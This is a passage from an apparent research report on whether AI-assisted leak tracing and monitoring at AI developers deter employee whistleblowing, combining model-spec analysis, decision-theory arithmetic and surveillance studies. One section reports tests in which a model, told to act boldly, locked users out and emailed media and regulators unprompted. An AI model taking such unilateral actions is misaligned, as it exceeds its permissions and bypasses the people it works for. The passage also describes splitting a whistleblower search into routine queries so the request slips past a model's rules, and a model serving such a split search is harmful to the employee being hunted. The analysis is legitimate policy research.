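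The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. Its own fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's instructions, then those of the business that built the application, and then the user's. In a leak investigation at OpenAI, all of these come from the company itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow this order "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case." According to Mowshowitz, the new version of the Spec also tells the model to flag its disagreements while supporting human oversight. A model that followed the Spec might therefore object to a search for a whistleblower, but it would carry out the search unless doing so broke one of the fixed rules.

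Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, leaves more to the model's judgment. The January 2026 version lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh, and tells Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even when they come from Anthropic. Claude therefore has better grounds to refuse than ChatGPT has under OpenAI's order of authority. However, Claude would have to conclude that the search was seriously unethical, and a security team would presumably describe it as an attempt to find someone who had broken a confidentiality agreement. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized internal version might follow different rules.

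Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Those rules would do little to protect a whistleblower, because the manager who orders a search for the whistleblower is one of the humans in control.

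In practice, a security team can get around all such rules because it never has to ask a model to find a whistleblower. It can ask the model which documents mention a six-day test period, then use ordinary software, which has no rules of conduct, to look up who opened them. The model receives a routine search request that doesn't reveal that one of the readers went to a regulator first.

### Models that report wrongdoing

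Researchers have found that some models will report wrongdoing without being instructed to. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes pre-release tests that put Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When the testers gave it command-line access and told it to act boldly, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. In one example, it wrote to the US drug regulator about falsified safety data from a clinical trial.

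Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested models from several developers on a wider range of staged misconduct. Some model families contacted outsiders far more often than others. Prompts encouraging the model to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed procedure that gave the model something else to do.

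On these results, an employee should not expect a leak-tracing model to report its operators. Such a tool would have a narrow job and a set procedure, and its owner would have no reason to tell it to act boldly. Developers have also discouraged models from reporting. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to treat unauthorized whistleblowing as basically ruled out for now, because the company does not think Claude's judgment is good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. A model would help a human whistleblower most by refusing to help identify her, but neither study tested whether a model would do this.

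The same tendency could also hurt a whistleblower. An assistant that acts on its own reading of events might see an employee copying test results at night for a lawful report and conclude that she is stealing them. If it alerted the security team, it would expose her report. No developer has disclosed such a case, but the assistant would have the same ambiguous evidence as a human investigator.

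## How the risk of being identified changes the decision to report

An employee who knows about a dangerous test result has to decide whether telling someone is worth the risk. Her decision can be written as an inequality. She reports if

p × V > q × L

Here p is the chance that her report works, V is the value she places on that, q is the chance that the company identifies and punishes her, and L is what she would then lose. Monitoring mainly raises q.

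Suppose she would value a delayed launch as much as $400,000 of her own money and gives her report a 50% chance of achieving it. The left side is then worth $200,000. Suppose also that she would lose $2 million in pay and equity, close to what Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The highest risk she will accept is

0.50 × $400,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 10%

If she thinks the risk of being identified is 5%, her expected loss is $100,000 and she reports. If new monitoring leads her to think the risk is 15%, her expected loss rises to $300,000 and she stays silent, although the danger she would report and her evidence for it are the same.

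These numbers are invented, and the threshold differs a great deal between people:

| Employee | Chance the report works | Value of success | Possible loss | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee above | 50% | $400,000 | $2 million | 10% |
| Expects managers to ignore her | 20% | $400,000 | $2 million | 4% |
| Joined recently and holds little equity | 50% | $400,000 | $500,000 | 40% |
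| Believes that lives are at stake | 50% | $2 million | $2 million | 50% |

A rise in risk from 5% to 15% changes only the first employee's decision. The second stays silent at both levels, and the other two report at both. Monitoring therefore deters the people whose thresholds lie between the old risk and the new one. It may deter senior staff more than newcomers, because senior staff tend to have more equity to lose.

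The same arithmetic applies to the people a company does want to deter. An employee who would leak a launch date for attention he values at $20,000 has a threshold of 1%, even if he is certain to get that attention. A 5% risk already deters him, so raising it to 15% gains the company nothing in his case. A spy who expects $10 million and fears a loss worth $20 million has a threshold of 50%, so neither risk deters him. Some real leakers will have thresholds between 5% and 15%, so the extra monitoring would stop some leaks, but it would also silence the employee with the test result.

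The inequality doesn't account for caution or a sense of duty. Losing most of one's savings probably hurts more than five times as much as losing a fifth of that amount, so a cautious person's threshold would be below 10%. Other people report because they think it is their duty and never make the calculation. Also, q combines the chance that the company identifies her with the chance that it then punishes her. If she thinks the company has a 50% chance of punishing her once it identifies her, she can accept a 20% chance of being identified.

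### What employees believe about monitoring

An employee cannot look up q, so she acts on her own estimate. A rumor that raises her estimate from 2% to 15% stops her from reporting, even if the rumor is false. If she believes the risk is 5% when it is 40%, she reports, and the company may well identify her, which could deter her colleagues once they hear about it.

OpenAI reportedly has a tool for tracing leaks, but no case of it successfully tracing one has become public. Employees can't tell from this whether the tool has never worked or the company has kept its successes quiet. An employee with $2 million at stake has some reason to assume that it works.

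A company that wants to stop leaks has little incentive to correct an employee who overestimates its monitoring. That belief deters leakers at no expense to the company. But the company cannot limit the belief to leakers, because employees who are thinking of calling a regulator hear the same rumors.

### A smaller candidate set raises everyone's risk

In the earlier example of a leak about shortened safety tests, nine employees had opened all three of the relevant documents. Suppose the company cannot tell the nine apart and dismisses one at random. Each faces a risk of one in nine, or about 11%, which is just above the 10% threshold, so the employee with the test result would stay silent. If 60 people had opened the documents, the risk would be under 2% and the employee would speak up.

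The eight colleagues who said nothing run the same 11% risk as the source, so they have a reason to discourage her from speaking, even if they agree with her about the launch. She may also hold back for their sake, since anyone dismissed is eight times as likely to be one of them as to be her.

If she expects another of the nine to talk anyway, she will face the 11% risk whether or not she speaks, so speaking adds little to it. A small group could therefore stay silent for months and then make several disclosures at once.

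### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

The inequality follows an older theory of chilling effects. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) treated them as a branch of decision theory, and its account is still the leading one in US law. Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) describes that account in detail and argues that it is mostly wrong.

Schauer's theory depends on legal uncertainty. A person may know that what she wants to say is lawful and still fear that a court will decide otherwise, or that defending herself will cost too much. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), finding that an Alabama libel rule would deter even true criticism of officials because critics would doubt that they could prove it in court.

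For an employee at an AI developer, this means anonymity can make up for unclear law. Suppose the company will punish her if it identifies her and no statute protects her. If it is certain to identify her, she has to be more than 90% sure of the statute's protection to keep her risk of punishment below 10%. If it has only a 30% chance of identifying her, she needs to be only about 67% sure. Schauer's account therefore predicts that monitoring will silence the most people where the law is least clear, as it is for many safety concerns. It also predicts that a clear statute would undo much of the damage.

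Schauer had official penalties in mind, such as fines, prison and civil liability, whereas an employee mostly fears her employer. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, discusses a closer case, in which petition signers objected to a rule that would make their names public. They feared harassment and retaliation from private citizens, not the government. Leak tracing creates a similar problem, since the security team may do no more than identify the employee and leave a manager or future employer to retaliate.

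Penney objects that people rarely weigh costs and benefits in this way. They often do not know the law, and research on crime has found the effects of deterrence to be "modest to negligible." He also points out that fewer people read Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. Fear of legal punishment does not explain the drop well, because reading those articles was legal and there were no news reports of arrests for it.

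In Penney's own theory, people who are unsure what to do follow what others do or seem to approve of. He draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, and people judging alone gave widely different answers. Groups of three settled on a shared answer, which their members kept to when they later judged alone. Surveillance adds to the pressure to conform because it makes unusual behavior easier to notice and because people seldom know who is watching or why.

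This theory predicts that in a monitored workplace, what colleagues visibly do will matter more than what the law allows. If nobody on a team has questioned a launch in writing, a new member who knows that the company reads the team's channel will probably not be the first, even if it would be perfectly safe. Penney also argues that chilling effects produce conforming speech as well as silence, so monitoring should change what people write. A tester might report that the results are "a bit noisy" when she thinks they are alarming.

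Penney expects the deterrent effect to grow as the threat becomes more personal, with a general rule deterring people least, awareness of surveillance deterring them more, and a warning addressed to one person deterring most. A message from the security team asking an employee why she opened a certain file should therefore deter her from reporting more than a rule in the staff handbook would.

Conformity could also encourage reporting. On a safety team whose members often raise objections, a person who feels watched might object more readily because that is what her colleagues do. Schauer's account does not obviously explain this, so such a team would be useful for comparing the theories.

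Both theories probably describe part of what happens. An employee who is considering a complaint to a regulator may think about it for weeks, consult a lawyer and know exactly how much equity she could lose. The inequality fits her fairly well, and research on people who break laws they have barely heard of is weak evidence about her. Penney's theory seems more plausible for a remark in a chat channel, which takes a few seconds to write. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) lists social ostracism, job loss and legal sanctions among the consequences whose mere possibility may silence lawful speech. Ostracism is probably what most people fear when they make a casual remark.

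### Hiding the source behind random inspections

A regulator can expose an employee by acting on her report, even if she sent it in complete secrecy. If inspectors arrive a week later and ask for one particular set of test results, the company will suspect that somebody talked.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game with three players. The first may be doing something wrong, the second can see it, and the third is an authority that wants to intervene but has only the witness's word, which it cannot verify. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the witness if the authority intervenes.

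Suppose a regulator inspects a developer after 80% of the reports it receives and never inspects otherwise. Only one employee could have reported, so an inspection proves that she did. The company threatens to dismiss her after any inspection. If she believes this, she stays silent, no inspection takes place, and the company never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the regulator also inspects 30% of the time when it has heard nothing. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance she would report, it can work out how likely it is that she caused an inspection:

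- She reported and an inspection followed: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- She was silent and an inspection followed anyway: 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27
- Chance that she reported, given an inspection: 0.08 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23%

To keep its threat credible, the company would have to dismiss a useful employee after inspections she probably had nothing to do with, even if it had already frightened her into silence. This makes the threat harder to maintain, and if the company gives it up, she can report.

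The random inspections do not protect her from a company that is willing to accept that loss, because her report would still raise the chance of an inspection from 30% to 80%, and with it the chance that she loses her job. Blurring deters retaliation by making it wasteful, so it works best when the employee is hard to replace, as many AI researchers are.

It also has a drawback for the authority, which must inspect some innocent companies and ignore some true reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that the authority has to accept this, because informants will stop reporting if it responds too closely to what they say.

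Monitoring weakens the protection by giving the company a second source of information. Suppose its logs show that the employee opened the test results shortly before the inspection, and that someone who reported is five times as likely to have done this as someone who did not. The 0.08 in the calculation becomes 0.40, and the chance that she reported rises from 23% to about 60%. The regulator could compensate by inspecting more often, but if the company can read her message to the regulator, no number of random inspections will conceal that she reported.

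A similar problem could arise when an outside evaluator checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests protecting company secrets by recording which files the reviewers read and escorting them on site. These precautions are sensible, but if a reviewer interviews an employee in the morning and asks for an obscure test log in the afternoon, the company may be able to tell from its records who mentioned it.

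### How concerns move to other routes

The opening example gave the employee only one way to report. In practice she can choose among several, and monitoring makes some much riskier than others. The table below uses the same stakes of $400,000 and $2 million, with invented probabilities. The expected gain is p × V minus q × L.

| Route | Chance it works | Risk before and after monitoring | Expected gain before | Expected gain after |
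|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written memo to her manager | 50% | 5%, then 15% | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Conversation with her manager | 25% | 2%, then 3% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Call to a regulator from a private phone | 30% | 4%, then 5% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Once the monitoring starts, she talks to her manager instead of writing the memo. She could still truthfully say in a survey that she had raised her concern, but the chance that anyone acts on it has fallen by half.

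Telling a manager about a problem is less effective than writing a memo, partly because the manager has to remember the details and repeat them to somebody with more authority. A memo can reach the board with the test figures intact. Without one, the employee also has no written proof that she gave a warning, which she may need if the company later dismisses her. After an accident, investigators would find it harder to establish who knew about the problem.

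If her manager is known to dismiss such worries, a conversation might have only a 10% chance of working. With monitoring, its expected gain would then be −$20,000, and calling the regulator would be her best option. She would skip the internal channels, whereas without monitoring she would have written to her manager first. This might not harm the public, because a regulator can sometimes force a change that a manager would refuse.

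*Third-party compliance reviews* cites research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. But it also warns that staff may hide things from reviewers because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or expect nothing to change. It describes a possible "code of silence" when a whole group stands to gain, as employees do when a launch raises the value of their shares.

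Monitoring may do the most harm before anyone has decided to report. The early signs of a dangerous model can be small oddities that several people notice separately. Suppose three testers each start with a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and each then sees a different result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Each tester alone should put the probability of danger at about 14%. If they compared notes and their results were independent, they should put it at about 59%.

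A report about a danger that does not exist will presumably fail, so these figures also limit the chance that a report works. With the same stakes as before, a tester on her own would accept at most about a 3% risk of being identified, and one who had heard from the other two would accept up to about 12%. At a risk of 5%, only the tester who had heard from the others would report. Monitoring that discourages the three from messaging each other can therefore prevent a report even if it does not make reporting riskier.

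Colleagues also talk to find out whether they would be alone in reporting. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender with several potential victims. When conviction carries a severe punishment, each victim is more willing to report if she expects the others to report too. Her report then depends partly on that expectation, and in the model the reports can become almost worthless as evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offense.

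This reasoning applies only partly to safety testing. An offender who fears severe punishment avoids harming several people, so a victim has reason to doubt that others have anything to report. But everyone who works on a faulty safety test can usually see the fault, so a tester should find support more easily. The warning about evidence still applies, because three complaints written after a long discussion may contain only one person's observation. An investigator would want the notes each tester made before they talked, but testers who know that the company reads their notes may not write them.

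### When monitoring helps the person who reports

The same records can protect a whistleblower. A company archive may preserve her original warning, the replies to it and the test results as they were before somebody edited them. If a manager dismisses her and blames poor performance, dated messages may show that he praised her work until the week she objected.

Monitoring covers managers too, and a manager who expects others to read his messages takes a risk if he plans to punish an employee for reporting. Suppose monitoring raises the chance that the company identifies her from 5% to 15%, but the records make retaliation so hard to hide that, if the company did identify her, it would punish her only half the time. Her overall risk of punishment is then 7.5%, which is below the highest risk she would accept, so she still reports.

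Access records can also clear innocent employees. Without them, a manager who wants to find a leaker may suspect the loudest critic. A log showing that the critic never opened the leaked document gives her some defense. If employees trust the company to use its logs this way, they may voice criticism more freely within the company because they are less likely to be blamed for someone else's leak.

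Clearing one person raises the suspicion on everyone who remains. If the records clear five of the nine readers, the risk for each of the other four rises from 11% to 25%. This protects the five, but if one of the four made a lawful report to a regulator, it also makes her easier to identify.

Some monitoring might increase the number of employees in a position to report a problem, provided that the company shares more information with staff in return. A company that cannot detect theft may protect its secrets by letting fewer people see them. If it shows a test report to nine employees instead of 60, fewer people can notice a problem, and each of them is easier to identify.

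Most of these benefits depend on who can get the records. The company can search them within hours, while a dismissed employee may need a lawyer and months of litigation to obtain them, if the company has kept them. An employee has to decide whether to report before she knows whether she will ever see them.

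## What studies have measured about surveillance and speaking up

No published study has tested whether monitoring by a language model deters whistleblowing at an AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from people whose jobs were not at risk, such as web users, or from workplaces where nobody was known to be trying to identify a whistleblower. It supports the idea that surveillance silences some people, but it is a poor guide to how many AI researchers would stay silent.

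### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents, and millions of people learned that the US government might be watching them online. Because so many people learned this in the same month, researchers could compare people's behavior before and after.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he took from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media. They drew more than 81 million views in all.

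Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Since this could have been part of a longer decline, Penney fitted a model that separates the existing trend from the effect of the news:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the study began) + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change when they came out, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward. A chilling effect should make β₂ negative. If the effect grows over time, β₃ should be negative too.

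In Penney's model of all 48 articles, views fell immediately by about 995,000, a third of the previous month's total, but the trend did not change significantly. Fighting between Israel and Hamas had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney removed that article, the immediate fall was 24%, and the trend reversed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. His evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one article. He had good reason to remove it, because a surge of readers near the end of the period would hide a decline.

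Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell in June 2013, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that a reader worried about surveillance would have less reason to avoid.

| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 on terrorism that raise the most privacy concerns | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | Just over 19% | No |
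| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Subtracting the general fall of 15% leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain. The domestic security articles make this estimate less certain. Their fall was not statistically significant, meaning the monthly figures were too noisy to rule out chance. If the measured fall is accurate, the most sensitive terrorism articles were only about seven points below a similar group. When Penney corrected for each month's traffic tending to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened to about 18 points. The direction of the result is fairly solid, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

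Penney also asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Most people probably would not have changed what they read, so the drop may have come from a minority. That fits the earlier calculation about reporting, in which added risk deters only some people.

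Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied the same event using Google Trends, which publishes the relative popularity of search terms. They covered 282 terms in 11 countries and had independent raters score each term's sensitivity. In the paper's 2015 version, they concluded that people became less likely to use terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney puts this drop at 5%, about half the drop he found in his own study after subtracting the general decline.

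In a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote that there were many reasons to expect no effect, including that few people might be interested in the disclosures.

Because both studies examined the same event, anything else that turned people away from these subjects in the summer of 2013 could have affected both results. The studies therefore support each other less than studies of different events would.

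### Evidence that the effect was small or brief

Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, reached a more skeptical conclusion from several datasets on web use, mostly in the United States. He compared the three weeks before the first news reports with the 30 weeks after.

The share of people searching for "privacy" on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the birth of a British prince that July raised searches about the baby by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Use of Tor, software that hides a person's location and browsing habits, rose by up to 10%, but only from the third week to the fifth. At its peak, the increase was about 15,000 users nationwide. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% and then fell below their original level, although the news coverage continued.

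Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement did remain above their earlier level throughout the 30 weeks, but Preibusch could not rule out a seasonal effect because he had no comparable data for the previous year.

These findings conflict with Penney's less than they seem to. Preibusch mostly measured whether people took more interest in privacy or acted to protect it, while Penney measured whether they avoided a risky subject. Installing Tor takes effort, unlike avoiding an article. If employees are like web users in this respect, monitoring would lead more of them to drop a concern than to look for a safer way to raise it. That would be worse for safety than if they just raised their concerns through other channels.

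Surveys have found a much larger effect than Preibusch's records show. According to the Pew Research Center (2015), 25% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat," and 17% said the same about their use of search engines. One might expect a change that common to show more clearly in search data, although people could have changed their habits in ways Preibusch did not measure. He distrusted such surveys in general, because respondents are not bound by their answers and may say whatever sounds respectable. The same caution applies to any survey that asks employees whether monitoring has silenced them.

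### An experiment on unpopular opinions

Elizabeth Stoycheff directly tested whether surveillance makes people keep quiet. She started from the spiral of silence, the theory that people are less likely to say what they think when they believe most others disagree. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes her study as an examination of how government monitoring changes that tendency.

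In one study, 255 participants saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and indicated how willing they would be to respond publicly. Some had first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Among those who read it, people who considered surveillance justified became less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority, while the opinions of others made little difference to people who considered it unjustified.

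This experiment resembles internal dissent more closely than a count of Wikipedia readers does, because an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe while her colleagues celebrate it also holds a minority opinion. It suggests that staff who accept their employer's security reasons for monitoring might be among the easiest to silence. But the finding rests on comparisons between small groups within a modest sample, and such patterns arise by chance fairly often. Participants also only predicted their own behavior, and none of them could lose a job over an answer about airstrikes.

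### How employees react to monitoring

Research on monitoring at work mostly concerns productivity. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found that workers have more positive attitudes when employers monitor them openly and less invasively. The version published in 2022 covered 94 samples with about 23,000 people in total. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but did find that monitoring increased stress.

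This is the broadest evidence on workplace monitoring, but reporting of wrongdoing was not among its main outcomes. Better attitudes also don't necessarily mean more reports. A developer that openly explained how it traces leaks might gain some goodwill but also convince its staff that it could identify them.

Monitoring may even increase the rule-breaking it is meant to prevent. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to report stealing office equipment, ignoring instructions and deliberately working slowly. Employers might simply monitor staff who already misbehave, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored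 half cheated more. The article, written for general readers, does not give the size of the difference.

The researchers think this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for what they do. In the follow-up questions, monitored participants more often held the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their own behavior. The effect was weaker when the researchers treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

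Whistleblowing usually requires a person to feel responsible for dealing with a problem. If monitoring weakens that feeling, a tester who sees an alarming result might assume that whoever reads the logs will handle it. Thiel and colleagues did not test this, and cheating on a short task is very different from ignoring a dangerous model. The experiment is more useful as a warning to security teams that assume more monitoring always means fewer leaks.

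Other research has found benefits from monitoring. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that it has reduced theft by restaurant workers. They add that studies in favor of monitoring generally concern a single kind of misconduct that brings an immediate response, such as theft by retail workers who know they will be fired if a camera catches them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. These examples all involve a specific, well-understood check. An employee who knows that the company can search all her messages, but not what it looks for, can less easily predict what will bring a response.

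### Monitoring by AI

*The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review of research on digital workplaces, concludes that surveillance by an algorithm can reduce people's sense of autonomy and increase their resistance more than equivalent surveillance by a person. The difference is greater when the purpose is to judge people than when it is to help them improve.

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared algorithmic and human surveillance in four experiments with 1,195 participants in total. Some participants recalled being monitored in their own lives, some generated ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly evaluated them, and others imagined working in a call center. In several experiments, people under algorithmic surveillance felt less free and criticized the surveillance more than those under human surveillance did.

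Monitoring by AI led people to speak up more, but only in the narrow sense that they criticized the surveillance itself. Meta's employees similarly petitioned against the company's tracking software. People who complain about being watched may still keep quiet about a failed safety test, because someone who reports the test might be one of only nine possible sources, rather than one of hundreds who signed a petition.

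Recent work also links algorithmic management to employee voice, the research term for speaking up about problems or ideas at work. *Responsible workplace data governance and organizational performance*, a 2026 study of Chinese listed companies, cites evidence that algorithmic control can discourage voice when employees believe that decisions are automated, opaque or hard to challenge. This is a secondhand claim about everyday management, with no estimate of how many employees stop speaking up. *When resilience backfires*, also from 2026, deals with AI-based surveillance itself, but it focuses on employees' autonomy and distress.

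*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) has the strongest design of the recent studies and tests AI as a way to collect employees' views. Researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm to have no structured way to raise concerns, to answer surveys run by people, or to talk to an AI system that asked for their views. Random assignment kept more outspoken consultants from choosing a particular arrangement, which could have skewed the comparison.

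The study tests how listening affects performance, and it does not vary whether the employer searches staff messages. But a large employer with highly paid professional staff was willing to randomize how it listened to them, so a comparable study at an AI developer is at least conceivable, though a developer might be less willing to randomize its security.

### What happens at companies whose employees report more

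The largest dataset on reporting itself comes from company hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports, obtained from a company that provides whistleblowing systems to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The reports covered subjects such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The researchers did not receive names or the text of individual reports.

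*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary by the same researchers, gives effect sizes based on more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of their internal whistleblowing systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

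| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

If an average company had 100 pending lawsuits, a company with more internal reports would have about 96 a year later. According to U4, a research center on corruption, the published study found that such companies also had fewer and smaller government fines.

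Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers fix problems before they reach a court. If reports merely reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they did not. However, well-run companies might both encourage reporting and attract fewer lawsuits, even if the reports did nothing. The researchers' figures give some reason to suspect this, since companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less.

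If hotline reports fall after an AI developer introduces new monitoring, these findings are a reason not to treat the fall as good news. The study also found no evidence that companies with more hotline reports had more reports to regulators, so encouraging internal reports does not necessarily lead to more external ones. But Stubben and Welch did not measure how closely the companies monitored their staff. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that matter most here, because a model that could help plan a cyberattack may not lead to a lawsuit until somebody uses it that way.

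### Experiments on protection, rewards and being judged

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time. In a typical experiment, one volunteer plays a manager who can earn money by harming others, and another plays an employee who sees it happen and decides whether to report it. The stakes are small cash payments.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), varied protection from retaliation. When the employee needed only to claim a belief that misconduct had occurred, protection increased both true and false reports. The false reports gave the volunteer playing the prosecutor less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrence of misconduct. A stricter rule that required facts reduced this problem. The increase in true reports suggests that fear of retaliation suppresses them. The increase in false reports gives a developer a fair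 argument that some of the reports its monitoring deters would have been false.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested how financial rewards and social judgment affect whistleblowing. Financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report. When other participants could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower, reporting rose if they could clearly see the harm to the public and fell if they could not. An employee who reports a flaw in an unreleased model is in the second situation, because outsiders cannot see the danger she has prevented. If her employer identifies her, her colleagues may know only that she delayed the launch.

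How a company punishes wrongdoers also matters. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory test of internal reporting in which the company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which its authors consider the usual practice. Such a system may do harm, as the title indicates, and the authors warn that it can also create a false impression that a company is obeying the rules.

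These experiments are better evidence of causation than the hotline data, but the decision participants face is artificial. A volunteer who loses a few dollars for reporting leaves the laboratory an hour later and never sees the manager again. No participant in the three experiments was told that software would search their earlier messages to find out who had reported.

### Who reports anonymously

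Unlike laboratory studies, case histories involve real consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers, depending on how strictly one counts, and four received death threats.

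Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of cases, yet only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. The cases were bound to include mostly people who gave up anonymity, because the researchers needed public information on dozens of details about each case, and little is available when a source stays hidden. The 13% figure therefore doesn't show that most whistleblowers do not need anonymity. The dataset also contains nobody who considered reporting and decided against it, the group that monitoring would deter.

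The pattern seems different at AI companies. AIWI has documented 22 cases of insiders raising concerns, 16 of them anonymously (about 73%) and six under their own names. It observed that anonymous disclosures through journalists had far outpaced public ones within a year.

One would expect this if AI employees particularly feared being identified. It is weak evidence that monitoring caused the fear, because an employee with $2 million in equity has a reason to hide her name whether or not anyone reads her messages. The two figures were also collected differently, since AIWI counted anonymous sources in news stories, while the 30 cases required much fuller histories. And if monitoring had silenced most potential sources, the few who remained could still be mostly anonymous, so the proportion doesn't show whether the total number of sources fell.

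### Surveys of AI company staff

Asking employees is the most direct way to find out whether monitoring deters them from speaking up. AIWI developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. The questions cover awareness of concerns that could be raised, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised a report but had not announced results or the number of respondents.

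AIWI recruited participants through what it calls verified entry points, which give some initial indication of a person's identity and employer. The survey also includes questions about trivial details that only an insider would be likely to know, and AIWI later removes answers that contradict each other. These precautions are reasonable, because anyone could otherwise pose as an OpenAI researcher, but they cannot make the sample representative. People who hear about a whistleblowing survey and choose to answer it probably have stronger views on the subject than their colleagues.

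Fear of monitoring could bias the results in the opposite direction. AIWI tells people on a work device or an insecure network to switch before they begin. The employees who worry most about their employer's monitoring may decide not to take the survey, which would make monitoring appear less of a barrier than it is. AIWI's wording may not fully reassure them, because it promises "no metadata collection" but elsewhere states that AIWI monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses. AIWI could probably do this without identifying anyone, but a security-minded engineer may notice the contradiction.

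Every question in AIWI's survey is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects people at small companies, but it would make it harder to compare staff at a developer that reportedly traces leaks with staff at one that does not. AIWI does not intend to rank or compare companies anyway. The results could show how often employees name monitoring as a reason for silence, but not how many would have spoken up if they had not been monitored.

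Campaigners for published whistleblowing policies have interviewed current and former staff at leading AI developers. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One was uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel. Neither mentioned monitoring. The campaigners did not say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them, so the interviews can show possible barriers but not how common they are.

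### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

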